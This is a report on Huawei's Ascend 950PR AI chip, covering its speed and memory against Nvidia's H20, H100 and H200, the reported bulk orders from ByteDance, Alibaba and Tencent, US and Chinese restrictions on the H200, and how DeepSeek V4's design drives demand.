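- **How large is the result?** Twelve billion dollars could make Huawei the leading seller in China and still buy a small amount of computing power by Nvidia's standards.

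## The Ascend 950PR and the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Most of the orders behind the $12 billion forecast were for the Ascend 950PR. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which had largely avoided the 910C, reportedly ordered the new chip in bulk. Its memory is only half as fast as the 910C's, but the chip is cheaper and suits work that the three companies do in enormous volume.

### Speed and memory

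An AI chip runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, because it can multiply more numbers per second and fit more of them in memory, though the numbers are less precise. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. The 950PR supports 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, known as FP16, FP8 and FP4. The 910C lacks FP8, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* reports that it also lacks FP4.

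In September 2025 Xu promised that the 950PR would deliver 1 petaflop at FP8 and 2 petaflops at FP4. The 950PRs that Huawei sells are a little slower, because it switches off some of the 36 main computing cores on each chip, leaving 32 in one version and 28 in the other. Chipmakers often do this so they can sell chips with small defects. The 28-core version goes into the Atlas 350, a card Huawei launched on 20 March 2026.

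The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | Not supported | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
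| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

Huawei's figures for larger machines agree with the speeds in the first two rows. The *Atlas 800 AI Server* page lists 12.48 petaflops at FP4 and 6.43 at FP8 for a server with eight 950DTs, or 1.56 and 0.80 petaflops per chip. The 950DT uses the same compute die as the 950PR. Huawei gives 58.8 petaflops at FP8 for a machine with 64 of these chips, or 0.92 per chip.

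The H20's figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Nvidia advertises twice the FP8 speed shown in the table for the H100, but according to its datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips weights that developers have set to zero. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the speed without sparsity, which is the fair comparison with Huawei's numbers.

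The 950PR does arithmetic about three times as fast as the H20. It is a little less than half as fast as the H100 or H200, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. It has more memory than the H20 or H100, but its memory is slower than that of all three Nvidia chips, with 40% of the H20's bandwidth and a third of the H200's.

Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) ranks the 950PR well above the H20 and below the H200. That ranking is correct for arithmetic speed, but the H20 has faster memory, so a buyer who needs fast memory would rank the 950PR below it.

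The comparison with the 910C also depends on the number format. Sources told Reuters in March that the 950PR offered only a small improvement in raw computing power, according to a report carried by BNN Bloomberg. They may have compared the 950PR at 8 bits with the 910C at 16 bits, which Saleem puts at 800 trillion operations a second. When both chips run at 16 bits, the 950PR is about 40% slower. Its compute dies are also much smaller, at roughly 400 square millimetres each compared with 665 for the 910C, Epoch AI estimates.

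### The claim of 2.8 times the H20

At the Atlas 350's launch, Zhang Dixuan, head of Huawei's Ascend computing business, said the card delivered 1.56 petaflops at FP4, about 2.8 times as much as Nvidia's H20, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives the ratio as 2.87 and says nobody can verify it, because Nvidia's chips of that generation don't support FP4 natively.

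An H20 can save memory by storing a model's weights as 4-bit numbers, but it has no circuits for multiplying them in that form. It has to convert them to a longer format first, and then it calculates no faster than usual for that format. The H20 therefore has no FP4 speed to compare with Huawei's. Its highest speed in the table is 296 trillion operations a second at FP8. The Atlas 350's FP4 speed is 5.3 times that, not 2.87 times.

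The ratio does match the two chips' speeds at 16 bits, where the Atlas 350 performs 425 trillion operations a second and the H20 performs 148, a ratio of 2.87. Huawei's number probably comes from this comparison and became attached to the FP4 speed in the presentation or in reports of it. If so, it fairly compares the chips' 16-bit speeds but doesn't measure their FP4 speeds. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend 950 NPU Architecture Deep Dive* repeats the 2.87 but wrongly applies it to the H100, a far faster chip than the H20.

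Even a correct ratio of peak speeds overstates the difference users would notice. The Chinese site Mydrivers, cited by TrendForce, put the 950PR's advantage over the H20 at up to 60% in multimodal generation (such as producing images or video as well as text). The Atlas 350 draws 600 watts, 200 more than the H20. It still does about 1.8 times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as the H20, but less than half as much as an H100.

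### Why it suits prefill

The H20 and the 950PR have opposite strengths, so which is faster depends on the task. A model with 80 billion weights at 8 bits each fits on either chip, and processing each token takes about two operations per weight. At peak speed, a 32-core 950PR would read a single user's 10,000-token prompt in 1.7 seconds, and an H20 would take 5.4 seconds.

The H20 would then generate the answer faster. Each chip has to fetch 80 gigabytes of weights for every new token, so the H20 could generate 50 tokens a second and the 950PR 20. A 500-token answer would take 10 seconds on the H20 and 25 on the 950PR. For this one user, the 950PR would finish first overall only if the prompt were more than about 80 times as long as the answer.

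The 950PR does better than this in real services, which generate answers for many users with each read of the weights. Operators can also split the two stages between chips, using 950PRs to process prompts and chips with faster memory to generate answers. Huawei chose the 910C for generating answers until the 950DT arrived.

Demand for prefill was growing. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, were making prompts longer, and that chips therefore needed more computing power to produce the first token of an answer. People who spoke to Reuters in March said customers were pleased with the 950PR's response speeds, which may refer partly to the wait for that first token. They also mentioned better compatibility with Nvidia's software.

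The other job Xu named for the 950PR was recommendation, which means choosing which video, product or post to show next. A recommendation system looks up many small records scattered across memory. The 910C fetches at least 512 bytes at a time, even when it needs far fewer, while the 950PR can fetch as few as 128. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run some of the largest recommendation systems in China, for short videos, shopping and social media, so they are natural customers for the 950PR even though it would be a poor choice for training.

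### From plans to bulk orders

Reports of large private orders began before Huawei was making the chip in volume. In December 2025 TechNode relayed a report by the Chinese site Icsmart that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. Icsmart's unnamed sources said Nvidia's suspension of H20 supplies in April 2025 had left ByteDance short of computing power, just as use of its chatbot Doubao and its cloud business Volcano Engine was rising quickly.

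A purchase of that size would be 47% of Huawei's $12 billion forecast. At the 950PR's original price, the same money would buy 800,000 cards, more than the 750,000 that Huawei planned to ship to all its customers. ByteDance must have intended to buy other Ascend products too, or to order more cards than it could realistically get.

The same report said a first batch, worth tens of billions of yuan, would soon enter delivery. In December the 950PR was still months from mass production, so the batch could hardly have been 950PRs. If it was 910Cs, 20 billion yuan would have bought about 220,000 chips at the price reported for early 2026, over a quarter of the Ascends Huawei shipped in China in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with what Reuters heard in March, that private companies were reluctant to buy the 910C. The 40 billion yuan was probably a budget, and the first batch probably came later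 or was smaller than reported.

Huawei sent samples of the 950PR to customers in January 2026. On 27 March, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that testing had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders. Those two people and a third, who knew of the companies' plans, also said that technology firms intended to use the 950PR more widely than earlier Ascend chips.

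A few weeks before DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April, The Information's five sources for the 950PR's price rise also said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of units. The companies wanted to sell access to V4 through their cloud services and use it in their own applications. No other report about these three buyers has as many sources or describes orders they had already placed.

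At the raised price of 60,000 yuan, 200,000 cards would be worth $1.7 billion and 500,000 would be worth $4.3 billion. The three companies' bulk orders could account for 14% to 36% of the forecast.

After V4's release, Reuters reported on 29 April that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were "reaching out to Huawei about new chip orders", citing three people who knew about the purchasing talks. Two of them said cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips were also trying to place orders. These were requests, and Reuters said output would probably fall short of demand. Two days later, the Financial Times reported the $12 billion forecast.

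These reports can't be added together, because the purchases ByteDance planned in December may be the same ones it tested for in January and ordered in April. Some of the late April requests may also have come from buyers who wanted to enlarge or speed up an existing order.

Sources also disagree on when mass production began. The Financial Times and Architects' Tech Alliance date it to March, and Epoch AI to the first quarter. Reuters' sources and The Information expected it in April. Huawei launched its first card with the chip on 20 March, so some sources may be counting from the first finished products and others from the start of larger volumes. JP Morgan estimates that going from wafer to package takes eight months, so all these dates must refer to a late stage of manufacturing.

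### How firm the orders were

These orders could fall through if the customers cancel or Huawei can't deliver. Neither of Reuters' two reports mentions a contract, a deposit or a penalty for cancelling. The Information's phrase "bulk orders" could mean anything from a reservation to a prepaid purchase.

Cancellations would not necessarily reduce Huawei's 2026 revenue much, because another buyer would probably take the chips while they are in short supply. Padded orders would start to matter only once supply improves.

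Late or incomplete delivery was the more serious risk, and ByteDance had already experienced it. According to Zuhair's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI Chips*, ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 but had received only about 30% of them when Reuters reported on the purchase. The company planned to use them for lighter inference work and keep its best Nvidia chips for more important jobs.

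If Icsmart was right that ByteDance bought almost no Ascends in 2025, the missing 70,000 or so either arrived in late 2024 or mostly never arrived. With a similar shortfall in 2026, a customer that ordered 300,000 950PRs would receive 90,000. Huawei has a better chance of filling its orders this time because it designed the 950PR around memory that is easier to get. The forecast may already allow for some shortfall, since its sources regarded production as the limit on revenue.

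The buyers have not confirmed the orders. ByteDance and Alibaba did not reply to Reuters in March, and neither they nor Tencent responded in April. They had good reasons to stay silent, because Washington had issued a warning about Ascend chips in 2025 and they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

Their cloud services provide little more information. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release. Reuters reported that Tencent ran it on "domestic nodes" and through Singapore. A domestic node is a server in China, which could contain any company's chips.

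### Budgets and other suppliers

Money was not the main obstacle to buying more Ascends. In May 2026 ByteDance was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double its 2025 level, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). It expected to fund much of that from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about $18 billion a year.

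The $5.6 billion that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Ascend chips would be 8% of a $70 billion capital budget, and the $12 billion Huawei forecast for all its AI chip revenue would be 17%. ByteDance alone could therefore have absorbed far more chips than it reportedly planned to buy from Huawei. These percentages don't measure Huawei's share of ByteDance's chip purchases, because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and data centres abroad.

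In June, ByteDance was also in talks to buy chips from two other Chinese companies, Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai and the search company Baidu, according to a Reuters report summarised in ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026). A deal would make Iluvatar ByteDance's third large Chinese supplier of AI chips, after Huawei and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon.

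ByteDance plans to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar, according to *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026). Analysts interviewed for *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) thought ByteDance's spending could help several smaller chipmakers, with Iluvatar in the best position to benefit.

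These talks suggest that ByteDance could not get enough chips from Huawei, did not want to depend on it, or both. Reuters' sources already counted Huawei among ByteDance's large suppliers in June, which is indirect evidence of real business between the two companies.

Alibaba has a stronger alternative in its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance is developing a chip too. A company with its own design can't fully escape the shortage, because it still needs a factory and memory. But it can keep the profit it would otherwise pay Huawei and adapt the chip to its own models. Over several years, these projects may threaten Huawei's sales to the two companies more than a cancelled order would.

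### Deliveries in the second half of 2026

On 17 September, Huawei said that its large machines with Ascend 950 chips had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). On the same day, Xu described the number of 950PRs on the market as modest.

Some of the new chips went to Huawei's own cloud business. Huawei scheduled a service renting out computing power on Ascend 950 clusters to open in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Overseas customers gained access on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also sell cloud computing, so Huawei was competing with three of its largest customers while they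 waited for its chips.

The first computing cluster built on the 950DT began operating in November in a coastal city in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. Huawei and several other Chinese companies built it for 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) to serve customers abroad. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 a chip, even the whole budget would buy only 7,500 chips.

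DeepSeek's plans were much larger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the company intended to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it was building there. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Given Xu's timetable for the 950DT, most of the revenue would probably fall in 2027.

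As of early December, no one appears to have published a count of the 950PRs delivered to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. All three were still looking for more chips. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 Nvidia H200s by August, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). In October, the three companies ordered a combined total of more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500s, with a list price of over $35 billion for the whole order, though Nvidia could not guarantee delivery, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026).

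## Beijing, Washington and the blocked Nvidia H200

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered the Ascend 950PR in bulk in the spring of 2026, when they could not get Nvidia's H200 in China. Washington had started to license the H200 in January, but none had arrived by late April. The orders behind the $12 billion forecast are therefore weak evidence of which chip the companies preferred. Better evidence comes from later in the year, when Beijing let in some H200s and the three companies ordered millions of a weaker Nvidia card.

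### From the H20 to the H200

Washington lifted its three-month halt on H20 sales in July 2025 and then began to license individual Chinese buyers. Fortune (2025) reported that a few had licences by late August, but that Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China in its latest quarter. The Trump administration wanted 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment.

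Beijing then ordered a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese chips in the meantime, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. The government was wary of American control over the country's supply of advanced chips. Officials told companies to stop ordering the H20, even though Washington had approved its sale. The H200 later also had Washington's approval but not Beijing's.

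President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department's export-control agency issued the matching rule on 13 January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then the agency had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip. From 15 January it considered each application on its merits, if the exporter met a series of conditions. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), includes these:

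- The chip must stay below two performance limits. One is a score of 21,000 for "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format it uses. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.
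- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the agency would still apply a presumption of denial to shipments from there to China. The chips therefore had to go to America first, where they incurred a 25% tariff. Washington imposed this tariff alongside the export rule and used the same performance thresholds for both, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

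Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", an argument close to Huang's for selling to China. By May, Reuters had reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### How the two sets of rules blocked the chip

A licence under the January rule allowed a Chinese company to use the H200 inside China or Macau. The agency would presume denial if ByteDance applied to use the chip in its own data centre in Malaysia, because the company has its headquarters in China.

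Beijing wanted nearly the opposite, though its position is harder to document than Washington's because most of the evidence comes from press reports of what officials told companies. When the American rule came out, investingLive (2026) noted that China was signalling it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances". *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said China was "rejecting" the H200. Beijing reportedly also told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

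A company that obeyed both governments had nowhere to put an H200. It could get an American licence for a data centre in Shanghai, but Chinese officials did not want the chip there. They would accept it in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, but the company was unlikely to get an American licence for that.

Beijing's instruction makes sense if its main worry was dependence on Nvidia. An H200 used in China does work that a Chinese chip might have done, and it ties the owner to a supplier that Washington had already cut off once. Those used abroad serve foreign users, whom Huawei could not supply anyway. Washington had long restricted chips for Chinese companies outside China, and the January rule did not change that policy.

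The deadlock eased in July. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

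That division suited Huawei well because Beijing was letting Nvidia in for training, where Huawei had the least to offer. Huawei's 950PR is an inference chip, and the 950DT, its planned training chip, was not yet on sale.

### What Nvidia sold to China in 2026

Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). These shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in July, according to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026). Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million.

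Sales then rose sharply, although both governments were restricting the H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave the figure on 17 November, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but 80% of the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei would average if it met its $12 billion forecast for the year.

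Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company's outlook for the next quarter assumes no data-centre chip sales to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). Kress's statement is stronger evidence of a halt than that assumption, which means little on its own because Nvidia made the same one in August for the quarter in which it went on to report the $2.4 billion.

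Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold, but prices on the unofficial market allow a rough estimate. One person told Reuters that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was therefore about 250,000 yuan per card, or $35,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy nearly 70,000 H200s. The real number was probably higher, because Nvidia's own price would not include the rest of the server or a dealer's margin. Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

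Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's licensed sales to China over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion, so if they included 600,000 chips, each would have cost less than $5,500. Nvidia or its partners may still own most of the stock, Nvidia may have recorded the sales under another country, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The American volume limit is a further complication, because Nvidia would have had to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers to license 600,000 for China.

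If the count of 600,000 H200s is even roughly right, Beijing was holding back a great deal of computing power. At 8-bit precision, that many H200s can do as much arithmetic per second as about 1.3 million of Huawei's 950PRs. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs to all its customers in 2026. Chinese companies were short of chips throughout this period.

### Nvidia's chips outside China

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips abroad. ByteDance reportedly does this in Malaysia, where another company can own the hardware and sell access to it over the internet.

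In May guidance, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies would use them. Those companies could avoid the licence requirement by renting chips from a foreign owner.

On 16 November the agency moved to close it. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, suppliers now need a licence for any data centre anywhere that serves China-based companies and has computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. A small research group could stay below that, but ByteDance would struggle to.

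Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are headquartered in the United States and file monthly reports. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which could spare part of ByteDance's work. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

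The agency wrote that it wanted to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Some of those chips may have gone to China. If the reports are right, Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth as much as Huawei's forecast AI chip revenue for 2026.

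Beijing had steered companies towards using Nvidia's hardware abroad, and Washington has now made that harder too. Some of the work may move back to China and add to demand for Ascends. That demand could hardly raise Huawei's revenue in 2026, because the US rule came late in the year and Huawei was already selling all the chips it could make. ByteDance also could not easily replace the Nvidia chips it rents in Malaysia with Ascends, because Huawei has few to spare for foreign customers.

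### What buyers would have preferred

ByteDance's reported budgets are the most direct evidence of what a large buyer wanted. The company planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if it could get permission, and about $5.6 billion on Ascends. If the two reports describe the same budget, Huawei would have received 29% of the total with Nvidia's chips available. ByteDance had bought almost no Ascends in 2025, so even this minority share would have been a big change.

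At $35,000 each, $14 billion would buy 400,000 H200s. ByteDance had received 10,000 by August. Even if Beijing had given ByteDance all of the approvals reported in July, the company would have had fewer than half of the 400,000.

The H200's price in the unofficial market shows how much some buyers valued it. The table below compares that price and the chip's speed with those of the 950PR, assuming the faster, 32-core version.

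| Chip and date | Price per card | Price per trillion FP8 operations a second | Price per GB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, planned price in March 2026 | 50,000 yuan | 54 yuan | 31 yuan |
| 950PR, later in 2026 | 80,000 yuan | 87 yuan | 50 yuan |
| H200, late 2025 | 250,000 yuan | 126 yuan | 52 yuan |
| H200, late October 2026 | 750,000 yuan | 379 yuan | 156 yuan |

By October 2026, sellers were asking over four times as much per unit of computing power for an H200 as for a 950PR, and three times as much per unit of memory bandwidth. The H200 prices include a share of the server, which explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that some customers, probably those training models, did not regard the 950PR as a substitute.

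Scarcity also pushed the price up. Buyers could not get all the 950PRs they wanted either, and a few desperate customers can set the price in a small unofficial market. Prices from late 2025 reflect conditions closer to normal. At those prices, the H200 cost about as much per unit of memory bandwidth as a 950PR did a year later, and more per unit of computing power. Huawei's chip could therefore compete on price with a freely available H200, at least for prefill.

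The October orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 seem to show a clearer preference for Nvidia. The card is weak enough to meet the American export limits. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, gives its price as about $11,400, almost exactly what a 950PR cost by then. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, four times as many cards as Huawei planned to sell to all its customers. The orders were mainly for inference, the work that the 950PR is meant to do.

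Much of that order was probably padding. According to Kwon's account of Reuters' reporting, Chinese companies ordered more than 6 million in total, while Nvidia can supply at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Nvidia told some customers that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Buyers who expect to receive so little have a good reason to order far more than they need.

If the three companies received 5% to 10% of their 3 million cards, they would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Their bulk orders for the 950PR in the spring were worth roughly $1.7 billion to $4.3 billion. On this more cautious reading, the companies wanted similar dollar amounts of both chips.

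The card's history also suggests that Chinese companies do not simply prefer Nvidia. They had been reluctant to buy its predecessor, the RTX 6000D, which performs about as well, because they thought it too expensive for its speed. They changed their minds after the export controls continued and the shortage of computing power got worse. The price of a 6000D, which Nvidia no longer makes, has since doubled in China.

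At least one company, listed in Shenzhen, placed a firm order. It disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s, and warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery. Nvidia planned to begin commercial shipments of the card in the first quarter of 2027, so it could not take revenue from Huawei in 2026.

*Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reported in July on a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at smaller Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. The companies were spending 30% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products and expected to spend 46% over the next 12 months.

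That is a large shift, but it would still leave 54% for foreign products. The survey was small, and it measured spending plans, which depend on what a company expects to be able to buy. It attributed part of Nvidia's expected decline to the H20, which was getting harder to find and which Beijing had urged companies not to use. The survey is therefore better evidence of planned spending than of which products the executives preferred.

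Xu's main argument for Ascend is assured supply, which is also the best reason a buyer might have to choose Huawei freely. By November 2026, supplies of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200 to Chinese customers had stopped. But Huawei's deliveries had also been unreliable, including those for ByteDance's 910B order.

In early 2026, the large private companies were mostly left with Huawei because Beijing and Washington had blocked the Nvidia H200, the alternative they most wanted for training. Still, the 950PR was more than a last resort. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to order it after tests that reportedly went well, whereas they had avoided the 910C even when they were short of chips. A good part of the demand for inference would probably have survived competition.

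### Demand for Ascend if H200 sales were free

If both governments had lifted their limits at the start of 2026, Huawei could have lost revenue through lower prices and fewer sales.

The price effect is easier to estimate. The rush of orders in the spring raised the price of a 950PR by 20%, or 10,000 yuan. If competition from the H200 had prevented that increase, Huawei would have earned 7.5 billion yuan less on 750,000 cards. That is about $1.1 billion, or 9% of the forecast.

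If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had cancelled all their bulk orders for the 950PR and nobody else had bought the chips, Huawei's forecast would have dropped from $12 billion to between $7.7 billion and $10.3 billion, still above the $7.5 billion for 2025. This is close to a worst case, because ByteDance reportedly meant to buy Ascends as well as Nvidia's chips, and in a shortage other customers would have bought most of the chips it didn't buy.

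Huawei also has customers who would not be free to choose Nvidia. Gao reports that China plans to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. That averages about $59 billion a year. Much of it will go to buildings and power equipment, but even a small share would be large relative to Huawei's forecast $12 billion in chip revenue.

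A loss of one or two billion dollars in 2026 therefore seems more likely than a collapse. The loss would be modest because Huawei had few chips to sell and its best-selling chip was suited to inference.

Unrestricted H200 sales would hurt Huawei more in 2027, when it hopes to sell the 950DT for training. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, a 950DT costs about $22 for each trillion 8-bit operations a second. An H200 at its late-2025 price costs about $18, even with a share of the server included. The 950DT provides cheaper memory bandwidth, but computing speed usually limits training. A laboratory that could buy either chip would therefore have a reason to train on Nvidia's, and the cost of changing its software would give it another.

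## DeepSeek V4 as a source of demand

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models on 24 April 2026, a week before the Financial Times reported Huawei's $12 billion forecast. V4 is an open model, so any company may download its weights and sell access to it. Alibaba, Tencent and many smaller cloud companies therefore needed their own chips to run V4, whereas the developer of a closed model has to find the chips for all its users.

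V4 also made Ascend a safer purchase. A cloud company that buys an unfamiliar chip risks finding that the models its customers want run badly on it. DeepSeek prepared V4 for Huawei's chips before releasing it, which removed much of that risk for at least one popular model.

### A large model that uses little of itself at a time

According to DeepSeek (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), V4-Pro has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers, and V4-Flash has 256 in each of its 43. In each layer, a token goes to six of these experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

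This design needs a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights in FP4 and most of the others in FP8, so V4-Pro takes up a little over 800 gigabytes. An operator would need at least seven 950PRs just to hold the model. For each token, though, the chips use only 3% of the weights.

The operator can spread the experts over many more chips. With 64 chips, each would hold six of the 384 experts in every layer and run them on tokens from any user. No single chip has to be very fast or hold much of the model, which suits Huawei's approach of linking many weaker chips. The drawback is heavy network traffic, because each token's data must travel to its experts and back in every layer.

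DeepSeek reduced the delay by splitting a layer's experts into groups, so that while a chip computes with one group, the network delivers the data for the next. Running one token through one expert takes 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and *d* is the width of the expert, 3,072 in V4-Pro. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte, so a link of 1 gigabyte a second can keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second. At that ratio, a 32-core 950PR at its full FP8 speed needs a link of about 150 gigabytes a second, and an H100 needs about 320.

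DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips. It reports that ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with good programs that lacked the overlap. V4 also keeps less data from earlier tokens in memory. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs a tenth as much memory for this data as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2.

V4's number formats favour the 950 series over older Ascends. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a guide for older Ascends that uses an 8-bit version of V4-Flash. That version takes up 300 gigabytes, about twice the original, and needs eight devices with 64 gigabytes each. A company that owned older Ascends therefore had a reason to buy 950s for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* states that existing hardware multiplies FP4 weights by FP8 data no faster than it multiplies two FP8 numbers, so the gain is mainly in memory.

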